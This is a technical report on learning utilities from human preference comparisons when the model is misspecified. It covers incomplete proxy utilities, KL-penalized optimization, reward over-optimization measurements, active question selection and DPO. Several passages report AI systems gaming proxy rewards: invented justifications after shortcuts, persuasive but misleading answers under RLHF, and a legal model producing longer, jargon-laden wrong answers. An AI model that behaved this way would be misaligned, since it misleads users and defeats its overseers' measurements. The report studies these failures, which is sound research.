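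In their 2004 paper on apprenticeship learning, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng describe a program that looks for a policy whose average features are within a distance $\delta$ of an expert's. By the same inequality, the policy's utility is then within $\delta$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1, so the program doesn't need to find the right weights. But if the feature map is wrong, and the true utility differs from the weighted sum by up to $\eta$ on some outcomes, the gap between the policy's utility and the expert's can grow by $2\eta$.

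### Right about five pairs in six

Held-out comparisons cannot establish that a model is accurate everywhere. Suppose a learned utility equals the true one, except that it scores a few rare outcomes, which together make up 1 in 1,000 draws, above everything else. At most 0.2% of random pairs contain such an outcome, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. A policy that maximizes the learned utility will produce those outcomes, which may be the worst available. If they were rarer, the model's accuracy would be higher but the policy's regret would be the same.

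An ordinary linear fit can fail in the same way as that contrived model. The chatbot user values an answer by the smaller of its accuracy $x_1$ and clarity $x_2$. If the training options are uniformly distributed on the unit square, the fitted weights are again equal by symmetry. They are positive because raising either feature never lowers her utility, so the model ranks answers by $x_1+x_2$.

To find how often it agrees with her, draw each option as an interval from its smaller feature to its larger one. She prefers the interval with the higher left end, and the model prefers the one with the higher midpoint. Two options involve four random numbers, $a<b<c<d$, which can form two intervals in three equally likely ways:

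- $[a,b]$ and $[c,d]$ are separate, and $[c,d]$ has both the higher left end and the higher midpoint.
- $[a,c]$ and $[b,d]$ overlap, and $[b,d]$ is higher on both.
- $[a,d]$ contains $[b,c]$. She prefers $[b,c]$, but the model prefers $[a,d]$ if $a+d>b+c$. This happens half the time, because replacing every number $u$ by $1-u$ reverses the inequality.

They disagree in half of the nested cases, or a sixth of all pairs, so the model is right on the other 5/6, or 83%. The same count applies to any two independent features with the same symmetric distribution, including the uncorrelated Gaussian features for which the earlier table gave 83%.

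Now suppose the chatbot has limited effort, $x_1+0.9\,x_2\le1$, with each feature between 0 and 1. Clarity takes slightly less effort than accuracy, so the linear policy raises clarity to 1 and uses the remaining effort on accuracy. It ends at (0.1, 1), which gives the user a utility of 0.1. The best choice is to make both features equal to $1/1.9\approx0.526$. The regret is 0.426, or 81% of the utility available.

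The guarantee still holds, but it is too weak to help. The best rescaling of the linear score is $(x_1+x_2)/2-\tfrac14$, which misses her utility by at most 1/4, so the guarantee limits regret only to 0.5. The average error over the square is 1/8, but the policy search does not pick a typical option. The linear score overrates the chosen answer by 0.2 and underrates the best one by 0.25. The regret is the sum of these two errors minus 0.024, the difference between the two answers' linear scores, and errors on other answers do not affect it. Answers like the chosen one are also rare in the data, since only 1% of the training options have features at least 0.9 apart.

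Without the budget, the linear policy would choose (1, 1), her favourite. With the budget, it must choose between options that trade one feature against the other, which linear models rank least accurately. If we draw pairs evenly along the budget line, the same model ranks only 57% of them correctly.

### When the robot can spend what the model leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when limited resources and missing attributes together are bound to cause harm. In their model, the state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ attributes, and the user's utility $U$ is continuous and increases with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint $C(s)\le0$, where $C$ is also continuous and increases with each attribute, limits which states are possible. The robot receives a proxy utility that increases with some of the attributes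 and ignores at least one. It then gradually changes the state until the proxy reaches its maximum.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. With invented starting values of (1, 1, 7, 7), utility is 16. If the system follows a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, raising these two equally and lowering the other two equally, utility first rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. A designer who checked before the peak would see the proxy and the true utility rising together.

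If the state converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

Their main theorem concerns how bad this gets. Consider the set of possible states worth at least $u$ to the user,

$$\{s:\;C(s)\le0\ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\}.$$

Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes the state either impossible or bad. Then for every incomplete proxy and every level $u$, optimizing the proxy drives utility to $u$ or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. One sufficient condition is that utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, each attribute has at least some minimum cost per unit, and the utility gained per unit of cost never rises as the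 attribute grows and tends to zero.

A small invented example shows how large the loss can be. A program divides a fixed household budget between heating and food, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts above or below an even split, so $x_1+x_2\le0$. The utility is $-e^{-x_1}-e^{-x_2}$, which is highest at the even split, where it equals −2. If the program instead maximizes a proxy that counts only heating, it moves money from food to heating until $x_2$ reaches its lowest allowed value. If that limit is −1, the utility falls to −3.1. It falls to −148 if the limit is −5, and to about −22,000 if the limit is −10.

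The low floor is therefore necessary for an arbitrarily large loss. In the recommender example, the attributes must stay at or above zero for $C$ to be increasing, so the utility can't fall below 14.1 when the system fully optimizes revenue and engagement. This limits the loss from the best state to 29%, which is still serious. The chatbot's features also have a floor of zero.

The harm also depends on diminishing returns. If the household's utility were simply $x_1+x_2$, moving money from food to heating would leave it unchanged, and leaving food out of the proxy would do no harm. An incomplete proxy can still do harm when the compactness condition fails. With a utility of $x_1+2x_2$, for example, the condition fails, but each unit moved from food to heating lowers utility by 1. The converse of the theorem guarantees only that some incomplete proxy can avoid the arbitrarily large loss.

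The theorem also assumes that the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but a learned utility may not. If all the comparisons came from households on the budget line, more heating would always mean less food. A linear fit to heating alone could then have a weight of zero or even the wrong sign, as with speed and smoothness, while a curved fit could peak at the even split. The theorem applies better when the comparisons come from situations where the attributes don't compete and the policy acts in situations where they do. It doesn't cover the chatbot's budget, where the model includes both features but combines them wrongly.

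Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. For both, they also assume a smooth, concave utility and a smooth, convex constraint. The first remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy matches the true utility as long as those attributes keep their starting values, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. This is difficult because the robot has to hold constant attributes that nobody has listed.

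The other remedy is for the user to give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals. This does not help in the worst case, because a wasteful robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before she can react. She would do best to switch such a robot off at once. The remedy therefore relies on the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only to improve the ones in the proxy. The user can then choose for each proxy the attributes that currently give her the most utility per unit of resource. In the recommender example these are the scarcest ones, so revenue and engagement are the right choice at (1, 1, 7, 7) but no longer at (5, 5, 5, 5). Each step improves her utility if the robot moves slowly enough for her to keep up. Combining the two remedies can bring her to the best possible state, but only if the assumptions of both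 hold.

### What a KL penalty changes

Developers of language models limit the search less selectively, with the KL penalty described at the start of the report. The penalized objective has an exact solution. For one prompt $x$, define

$$\pi_\tau(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\tau\log Z(x)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\tau)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\tau$, so $\pi_\tau$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each reply reweighted by $e^{r/\tau}$. Gans (2026) calls this an exponential tilt in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*.

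An error in the scale of the utility can change the policy a lot. Suppose the reference policy gives two replies equally often, their utilities differ by 1, and $\tau=0.5$. By the formula, the policy should favour the better reply by $e^2$, or about 7 to 1. If the user answers one question in five by tossing a coin, her fitted weights can be 2.3 times their correct size, as in the Gaussian example earlier. The odds then become $e^{4.6}$, or about 99 to 1, and the policy moves much further from the reference than the developer intended. Independent missing features shrink the weights, so they keep the policy closer to the reference than intended.

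We can extend the earlier guarantee to this case if the learned utility is within $\epsilon$ of the true one without any change of scale. Let $y^*$ be the best reply to the prompt. Always giving this reply would score $r(x,y^*)-\tau\log\big(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid x)\big)$ on the penalized objective, and $\pi_\tau$ must score at least as much. Hence

$$U^*(y^*)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\tau}\big[U^*(y)\big]\;\le\;2\epsilon+\tau\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid x)}.$$

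The last term is the price of caution, and it is high when the reference policy rarely gives the best reply.

Gans also compares the tilted policy with the reference. He assumes that each reply has some probability of being acceptable and that the learned utility equals this probability. The tilted policy is then at least as good as the reference, however weak the penalty. This result still holds if the learned utility has the wrong scale or is a curved function of acceptability, as long as the weight on a reply rises with its true acceptability. The tilted policy can be worse than the reference only if the model ranks some replies in the wrong order.

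He models such errors by writing the learned utility as

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is the true acceptability and $s$ is a spurious quality that the preference data happened to reward. Replies with acceptability $q$ then receive a weight of $e^{\alpha q/\tau}$ times the average of $e^{(1-\alpha)s/\tau}$ among such replies. As $\tau$ falls, the replies with the highest $s$ dominate that average, however rare they are.

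In his worked example, the reference policy has three possible replies. A good reply and a mediocre one each appear 49% of the time, with acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. A bad reply, with an acceptability of 0.4, appears 2% of the time but has a very high spurious score. With $\alpha=0.6$, the learned utilities are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad reply has the highest utility.

The learned utility would look fairly good on conventional checks. Over replies from the reference policy, it has a correlation of 0.88 with the true utility and ranks 92% of pairs of different replies correctly. Gans calculates that the average acceptability is 0.743 without any optimization and approaches 0.4 as the penalty goes to zero. The formula for $\pi_\tau$ gives the values in between.

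| Penalty $\tau$ | KL from reference | Average learned utility | Average true acceptability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| no optimization | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.036 | 0.59 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| towards 0 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The learned utility keeps rising as $\tau$ falls, but acceptability peaks near $\tau=0.036$ and drops below its starting value once $\tau$ is under about 0.008. Optimization first shifts probability from the mediocre reply to the good one. The bad reply overtakes the good one only when $\tau$ is low, because its learned utility is only 0.02 higher and it starts out about 25 times rarer. A scale error can move the policy past the peak, or further past it. If the learned utilities are twice as large as they should be, a developer who sets $\tau$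 to 0.01 gets the result for 0.005, which is much worse than no optimization.

Gans recommends a stronger penalty when developers doubt the learned utility. He also considers leaving the reference model unchanged and choosing among several of its replies to each request. Developers can then correct the weights without retraining the model, whereas a policy trained hard on one set of weights may rarely produce the replies that score highest under another set. This takes more computation per answer, and the selection step can also go wrong. If a program picks the highest-scoring of $n$ replies, its average loss compared with the best of those $n$ is at most $2n$ times the average error in the learned utility, because the largest error among the $n$ replies cannot exceed the sum of all their errors. Average accuracy on the reference model's replies therefore limits the loss when $n$ is small,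 but this guarantee weakens as $n$ grows.

### Ties and sudden changes of policy

Without a penalty, a small change in the learned weights can replace one policy with a very different one. If the chatbot's weight on clarity falls from 1 to 0.89 while its weight on accuracy stays at 1, the best feasible answer under the model moves from one end of the budget line to the other, from (0.1, 1) to (1, 0) in (accuracy, clarity). The extra clarity at the first point now adds less utility than the extra accuracy at the second.

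Xu proves that whenever a finite number of actions, but more than one, tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only best action. A policy that had chosen another must then switch. Xu constructs such a change by adding a small bonus $\epsilon$ to the long-run value of one tied action and solving for the reward that would produce the new values. This reward differs from the old one by at most $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$. Randomizing evenly over the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, since at least half of the probability still moves to the new best action at once.

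These jumps are compatible with the $2\epsilon$ guarantee. If two actions tie under the true utility, switching between them does not change the user's utility. A jump is dangerous when two actions tie under the learned utility only because it omits something that distinguishes them under the true utility. Xu gives the example of a language model that is rewarded only for correct final answers. Sound reasoning receives the same reward as a shortcut followed by an invented justification, so a trivial feature of the reward or the training can determine which one the model learns. He offers a similar explanation for models that shift from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones during RLHF.

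Developers can also use ties deliberately. If long and short solutions earn the same reward for accuracy, even a small penalty on length gives the short ones a higher total reward.

Entropy regularization, a bonus for randomness, removes the jumps. If the bonus has strength $\beta$, Xu shows that a change of at most $\delta$ in the reward moves at most $\delta/(2\beta(1-\gamma))$ of the probability in any state. However, the bonus also makes the policy sometimes take actions with lower estimated value. For a single reply, the KL penalty has the same effect, with a limit of $\delta/(2\tau)$. At $\tau=0.1$, an error of 0.01 can move at most 5% of the probability. At $\tau=0.005$, the limit is 100%, which is no restriction.

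### Measurements of over-optimization

Over-optimization is the stage of training in which the learned utility keeps rising while the true one falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known early measurements in 2023. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they knew the "true" score of every reply, and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true score first grows like $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, then falls once $K$ passes some value $K^*$.

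The square root follows from the tilted policy. When $\tau$ is large, optimization raises the average true utility by about $\mathrm{Cov}(U^*,r)/\tau$, and the divergence is about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\tau^2)$. Eliminating $\tau$ gives

$$\text{gain}\;\approx\;\rho\,\sigma\,\sqrt{2K},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the learned and true utilities over the reference policy's replies, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true one. In the three-reply example, this formula correctly predicts the gain of 0.01 at $\tau=1$.

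Early gains therefore depend on how well the model does on typical replies, but this does not determine $K^*$. If the two utilities were jointly Gaussian, the formula would be exact for every $K$, and the true utility would keep rising with $K$ as long as the correlation was positive. The true utility can start to fall only if the relation between the two utilities changes at extreme scores, as it does when a rare bad reply scores highest.

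*Revisiting scaling laws* points out that the 2023 law doesn't specify how the curve depends on the number of comparisons used to learn the utility, which a developer needs to know to choose $K$. When the model is wrong, more comparisons help only up to a point. If the fit converged to Gans's three learned utilities with unlimited data, the best divergence would still be 0.59.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a case with no early gain, in which researchers used a proxy reward to train a language model for legal reasoning. Over steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.342 and then −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% and then 33%. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards stayed near zero during training and was often negative, so the formula above would predict little or no initial benefit.

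The early decline was measured on only 84 questions and amounts to 14 fewer correct answers, so chance may account for some of it. The comparison before and after training is much more conclusive. On 320 held-out examples, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. The paper's Confidence Theater Score, which measures how lawyerly the answers look, rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

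The logged KL divergence was only about 0.007 at step 45, so it gave little warning. If that figure covered whole answers to similar questions, then by Pinsker's inequality accuracy could have changed by at most about 6 percentage points since the start of training. Accuracy fell by 17 points between steps 15 and 45 alone, so the figure is probably an average per token (a word or piece of a word). A 300-token answer would then have a total divergence of about 2, far above the best value in the three-reply example.

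## Choosing questions with a wrong model

A policy search guided by the learned utility tends to find outcomes that the model overrates. Active query selection uses the same model to choose questions, so an error in the model both influences which comparisons the user sees and distorts what the program learns from her answers.

### Two ways to pick the next comparison

The simpler method asks about the pair that the current model finds hardest to predict. A linear model predicts a tie when the index of a comparison is zero, and the pairs with an index of zero form its decision boundary. The program repeats three steps:

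1. Fit weights $\hat w$ to the answers so far.
2. Draw a set of candidate pairs and compute the feature difference $x=\phi(A)-\phi(B)$ for each.
3. Ask about the pair with the smallest $|\hat w^\top x|$, which is the one nearest the boundary.

This works well if the user's utility is linear and she never makes a mistake. The weight vectors consistent with all her answers so far make up the version space. If $\hat w$ lies near the middle of that space and the pair lies near the decision boundary of $\hat w$, either answer rules out roughly half of the space. Ten such answers leave about a thousandth of it.

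The other method, which Merker and colleagues use for the coffee robot, picks the pair with the highest mutual information between the answer and the weights. This is easiest to compute from the predicted answers:

$$I(x)=h\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w(x)]\big)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[h(p_w(x))\big],\qquad p_w(x)=\sigma(w^\top x).$$

Here $h(p)$ is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, and the averages run over the posterior. The program draws weight vectors from the posterior, computes each one's prediction for a candidate pair, and subtracts the average entropy of the predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. If two equally plausible weight vectors predict 90% and 10%, the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. It is 0.01 bits if they predict 90% and 80%, and zero if both predict 50%.

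The boundary method can't distinguish the first case from the last, because the average prediction is 50% in both. It may even choose a pair of nearly identical motions, since their index is close to zero under any weights.

### How a wrong model picks its own evidence

Both methods measure information about the weights of the assumed model. An answer might show that the utility is curved or that a feature is missing, but neither method counts this information because the model has no parameter for curvature or for the missing feature.

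An invented example shows how the choice of questions affects the fit. The user's utility is the square root of the distance from the laptop, but the robot models it as a single weight times the distance. The robot can ask her to compare a motion at distance 0 with a motion at distance 1 (the short question) or at distance 4 (the long question). The true utility differences are 1 and 2, so a weight of 1 fits the short question and a weight of 0.5 fits the long one. If she answers according to the Bradley–Terry model and the robot picks between the questions at random, the pseudo-true weight is about 0.56.

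The boundary method always selects the short question, because that question's index is four times smaller, and the weight converges to 1. The mutual-information method always selects the long question, because the predicted answer to it depends more strongly on the weight, and the weight converges to 0.5. For the same user, the learned value of distance is therefore twice as high with the boundary method.

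Either weight can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the robot already knows that a unit of distance from the person is worth 0.75. Moving from 0 to 1 unit away from the laptop, but one unit closer to the person, would raise the true utility by 0.25, but a robot with a weight of 0.5 declines. Moving from 0 to 4 units away from the laptop, but three units closer to the person, would lower the true utility by 0.25, but a robot with a weight of 1 accepts. More answers don't help, because the program never asks the question that would expose the error.

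Even the best weight vector in a wrong model class mispredicts some answers. A program that eliminates every vector that contradicts an answer will permanently discard the best one the first time it receives one of those answers.

### Simulated users who do not use a weighted sum

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared both methods with random questions. They were interested in moral judgments, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, where people may not reason by weighted sums. In each setting they simulated 50 users, who each answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. Most simulations used 3 to 15 features. The active methods chose each question from 1,000 random candidates. The final model was always a linear support vector machine, a classifier that can tolerate some wrong answers, so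 only the questions differed. The researchers measured how often this model predicted the user's choice on 1,000 new comparisons.

When the users had stable linear utilities and made no errors, both active methods beat random questions in every case. The researchers then introduced three kinds of mismatch.

- **Decision trees.** These users followed if-then rules, such as giving a higher utility to any patient over 50 regardless of exact age. With few features, the active methods did about as well as random questions or worse. With many features, the mutual-information method was marginally better after 30 comparisons.
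- **Interactions.** For these users, the importance of one feature depended on another. Accuracy fell as the number of interactions grew, but both active methods still beat random questions after 30 comparisons when there were far fewer interactions than features.
- **Missing features.** These users relied on features that the program could not see. The more features the researchers hid, the lower the accuracy and the smaller the gap between active and random questions.

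A shallow tree has only a few possible utility values, so many pairs tie. In Keswani and colleagues' definition, a user always picks the second option in a tie, which a weighted sum of feature differences cannot predict. Part of the low accuracy for tree users may therefore come from pairs whose options they value equally.

The missing features may have acted mainly as noise. If the features are independent and uniform between 1 and 10, hiding one with a typical weight adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.3 to the utility difference. In a separate simulation, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the mutual-information method still began to outperform random questions after as few as 20 comparisons. Hiding one feature should therefore harm active selection little, and hiding several should harm it more, as they found. If the hidden features were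 correlated with the visible ones, the weights on the visible features would also include some of the hidden features' effects, and the choice of questions would matter more.

The boundary method lost its advantage when this noise was large. This is to be expected, because the method selects near-ties, where a little noise can flip the answer.

Neither active method helped much when the user's weights varied from one question to the next. The mutual-information method assumes that pairs with large feature differences give more reliable answers, but this may not hold for such a user, because the noise also grows with those differences. Real people may be inconsistent in either way. In a kidney-allocation study that the paper cites, participants departed from their own majority choice 10% to 18% of the time on some repeated comparisons.

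Keswani and colleagues also simulated users who changed their minds partway through. With five features, the mutual-information method overtook random questions within 20 comparisons after the weights changed completely. With ten features, both active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because they kept choosing questions based on outdated answers.

The new comparisons in these tests were random pairs, so the results concern average accuracy and not regret.

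### When more questions lead to a worse model

Fifty comparisons may be too few to distinguish a method that learns slowly from one that converges to the wrong weights. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) focus on the second problem in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. They say active learning bias occurs when a model trained on selected questions has a higher expected loss than the best model in the same class. They measure the loss on the cases the model will have to predict (the target distribution) and study what happens as the number of questions grows.

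Their first experiments used ordinary regression, where the program observes a number instead of a choice. To learn a straight line as precisely as possible, the program should take half its measurements at each end of the range. If the true function is $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, these measurements give the line $x$, while the line that best fits the whole interval is $x-\tfrac16$. The first line's average squared error is six times the second's.

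In this kind of regression the best measurements don't depend on the answers, so the program could choose them all before seeing any data. It will therefore keep measuring at the ends however curved the data are. Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each. When the model could represent the truth, selected measurements lowered the error faster than random ones, and both reached the same level. When they fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve, selected measurements left a higher error than random ones. The bias grew with the degree of misspecification, even though the measurements followed the same pattern each time.

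The two lines in the straight-line example have the same slope and differ only by a constant. This constant cancels in every comparison, so it doesn't affect choices between options. But the slope can change too, as in the square-root example.

Their second set of experiments involved preferences. A simulated person decided whether to accept gambles that paid $G$ with probability $p$ and otherwise lost an amount $\ell$. The program assumed a simple form of expected utility theory, with one unknown parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

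$$V=p\,G^{\alpha}-(1-p)\,\ell^{\alpha}.$$

The probability of accepting was a logistic function of $V$. In the misspecified case, the person instead followed cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive model of choice under risk in which people distort probabilities and give losses extra weight. A coin toss that wins 100 or loses 60 has a positive value under the assumed model for every $\alpha$ above 0, so the model always predicts that the person will probably accept. Someone who weights losses 1.8 times as heavily as gains, with $\alpha=1$, will probably refuse, because $100-1.8\times60$ is negative.

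The program chose its questions from 200 random gambles, and the researchers scored its predictions on all 200. Selected questions led to the right model faster than random ones when the person followed expected utility theory, but they gave systematically worse predictions over 100 questions when the person followed prospect theory. Greater misspecification generally meant more bias, though the relationship was weaker than in the regressions.

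Sloman and colleagues found that assuming more noise reduces the bias. In the regressions, raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 eliminated the bias. To find out why, they kept the measurements chosen under the lower noise level and raised only the noise in the fitted model. The bias fell by nearly the same amount, so the reduction came mostly from the change to the fitted model rather than from better measurements.

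This remedy may do little to improve a policy. The score is the negative log-likelihood, in which the penalty for a given squared error is inversely proportional to the assumed variance, so increasing the standard deviation tenfold makes the penalty a hundred times smaller without changing the fitted line. The predictions become suitably cautious, but a robot using them would rank the options in much the same way.

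In a linear Bradley–Terry model, the program can offset the assumed noise by making all the weights larger, so the noise level matters only if a prior or a limit on the size of the weights prevents this. In the gamble experiment, the formula for $V$ fixes the scale, so assuming more noise changes the model, and the researchers report less bias there too. They also warn that assuming more noise weakens the conclusions a program can draw from a limited number of answers.

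### Representative, informative and de-amplifying questions

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, try to improve the questions themselves. They start by splitting the error of a fitted model into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the best approximation to it in the assumed class and $\hat f$ the fitted function, with all averages taken over the target distribution. Then

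$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big].$$

The first part is the error of the best function in the class, which no choice of questions can reduce. The second is the distance between the fitted function and that best function. The third is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign, which increases the total error, and negative when they tend to cancel.

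For the curve $x^2$, the best line has an average squared error of 1/180. The line through the ends is 1/6 higher everywhere, which adds 1/36 for a total of 1/30. The third part is zero, as Tang and colleagues note for linear regression, because the error of the best linear fit is uncorrelated with every linear function of the features. A designer who uses a weighted sum and measures squared error in utility can therefore reduce only the second part.

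They also prove an upper bound on the error, which is proportional to

$$C_\infty=\sup_x\frac{d_{\text{target}}(x)}{d_{\text{asked}}(x)},$$

the largest ratio between how common a question is in the target distribution and how often the program asks it. The bound becomes useless if the program never asks some question that matters later.

Their first method, R-I, multiplies the expected information by a factor that favours questions which bring the collection closer to the target distribution:

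$$\text{score}(x)=I(x)\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{D(\text{questions so far and }x)}{D(\text{questions so far})}\right).$$

Here $D$ is a statistical distance from the target distribution and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The full method, R-IDeA, adds a factor for de-amplification. A question is de-amplifying if the errors $\hat f-\bar f$ and $\bar f-f^*$ have the same sign on it, because moving the fit towards $\bar f$ then also moves it towards the truth. Since neither $\bar f$ nor $f^*$ is known, the program trains a second model to match the same answers while differing from the first by at least a set amount. It then favours questions on which the two models' predictions differ widely.

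The theoretical case for this last step has a gap. According to the theorem, a large enough distance between $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ guarantees that a question is de-amplifying, but distance does not determine the signs of the errors. For example, if the truth is 0, the best approximation is 1 and the fitted value is −4, the distance is large but the errors have opposite signs.

R-IDeA nevertheless had the lowest error in all three misspecified experiments: fitting a line to a quadratic curve, locating sound sources and choosing when to take blood samples. In the last two, its questions were less representative than those of any other method tested, so representativeness cannot explain its success. In the line-fitting experiment, the third part of the error is zero, so R-IDeA must have found a line closer to the best one. None of the experiments used preference comparisons, and there is not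 yet a systematic way to choose good values for the method's settings.

R-I and R-IDeA also require a target distribution. For a robot, this distribution should cover the choices its policy will face, which may differ from the comparisons in any existing data set.

### What random comparisons add, and what they cost

A simpler safeguard is to draw a fixed share $\rho$ of the questions at random from the target distribution. The program then asks every question at least $\rho$ times as often as it appears in the target, so $C_\infty$ is at most $1/\rho$. If one question in five is drawn this way, $C_\infty$ is at most 5.

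The random questions don't automatically correct the weights, since most of the data still come from the selected questions. In the square-root example, making one question in five random lowers the boundary method's weight from 1 to 0.82, but it raises the mutual-information method's weight only from 0.50 to 0.51, well short of 0.56.

To reach 0.56, the program has to weight the answers so that each question counts as much as it does in the target distribution. With the mutual-information method, only one question in ten is now the short one, but half should be, so each answer to the short question gets a weight of 5 and each answer to the long one gets 0.56. By a standard rule of thumb, 100 answers weighted this way are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones. Without the random questions, there would be no answers to the short question to reweight.

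When the model is right, random questions are less informative than selected ones. If the user's utility were linear with a weight of 0.5, replacing one selected question in five with a random one would require about 9% more answers for the same precision. That is a small increase for some protection against a wrong model, but it grows when informative questions are rare among the random ones. In a session of ten questions, only two would be random, too few to correct much. Sloman and colleagues recommend adding exploratory questions but did not test how many to add.

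### Aiming questions at what earlier teaching missed

A program can also choose better questions if it can tell which parts of its model are unreliable. Merker and colleagues consider a robot that has already watched a person demonstrate a task. The person may have paid attention to the laptop but not to her own distance from the arm, which would lead the robot to infer a wrong weight on personal distance with high confidence. A standard active learner would then use its first questions to correct that mistake.

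Their method sorts the features into three groups before asking anything. A statistical test on the demonstrations identifies the features that the person taught well and those she left underspecified. A language model reads the task description and votes ten times on whether each feature is relevant. The robot then builds a new Gaussian prior over the weights:

- For well-taught features, it keeps what the demonstrations suggested.
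- For underspecified features, it discards the demonstrations and makes the prior flat.
- For irrelevant features, it centres the prior on zero, and makes it narrower the more votes agree.

The robot still selects questions by mutual information. Most of the uncertainty is now in the underspecified features, so the chosen pairs tend to differ in those features. The robot can also tell the user which feature is uncertain and ask her to focus on it.

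The simulations covered 20 combinations of task and underspecified features, with a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil. On average, the new prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, measured by the true utility of the motions the robot ranked highest. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. A prior that corrected only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit seems to come from discarding the misleading demonstrations.

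In the study with 12 participants, the new prior and the explanations each improved the learned utility after ten questions, and using both improved it more than either alone. But the researchers told the participants the four goals and showed them examples of good motions, rather than having them supply their own preferences, and then judged the results by a fixed linear utility. All the conditions used the correct grouping of features, so the study did not test the step that finds underspecified features.

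In the simulations, explanations had a drawback when one feature was underspecified: the results peaked after a few questions and then declined. Users who attend to a single feature reveal nothing about how it should trade off against the others. As that feature's weight grows, the other weights have to shrink because their total size is limited. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

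The method needs a list of candidate features that includes everything the user cares about. If the language model wrongly labels one of them irrelevant, the prior on that feature's weight is centred on zero, and questions with explanations cannot correct the mistake because the program assumes that the user ignored the feature. The program gives no weight to a feature missing from the list and never asks about it.

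A listed feature can also measure the wrong thing. In a demonstration with a real robot arm carrying a knife, the program measured distance to the centre of the stove, so it could record a safe distance even when the arm passed close to the stove's edge. Better questions about that feature would not have fixed the problem.

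## Training the policy directly on preferences

Most of the methods so far fit a utility function first and then search for a policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate utility model. The policy still implicitly defines a utility model, which can be wrong.

### A policy that doubles as a utility model

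With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the best policy for a utility $r$ is the reference policy with each reply reweighted by $e^{r/\tau}$. Taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a user compares two replies to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes a statement about the policy alone:

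$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximize the likelihood of the answers under this formula. It is simpler than two-stage RLHF and takes less compute, because developers don't have to train a reward model or generate new replies during training.

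The policy's implicit utility is $r_\theta=\tau\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the policy could be any probability distribution, its implicit utility could match any utility, up to a constant for each prompt. But a language model has a limited number of parameters, so it can represent only some policies and therefore only some utilities.

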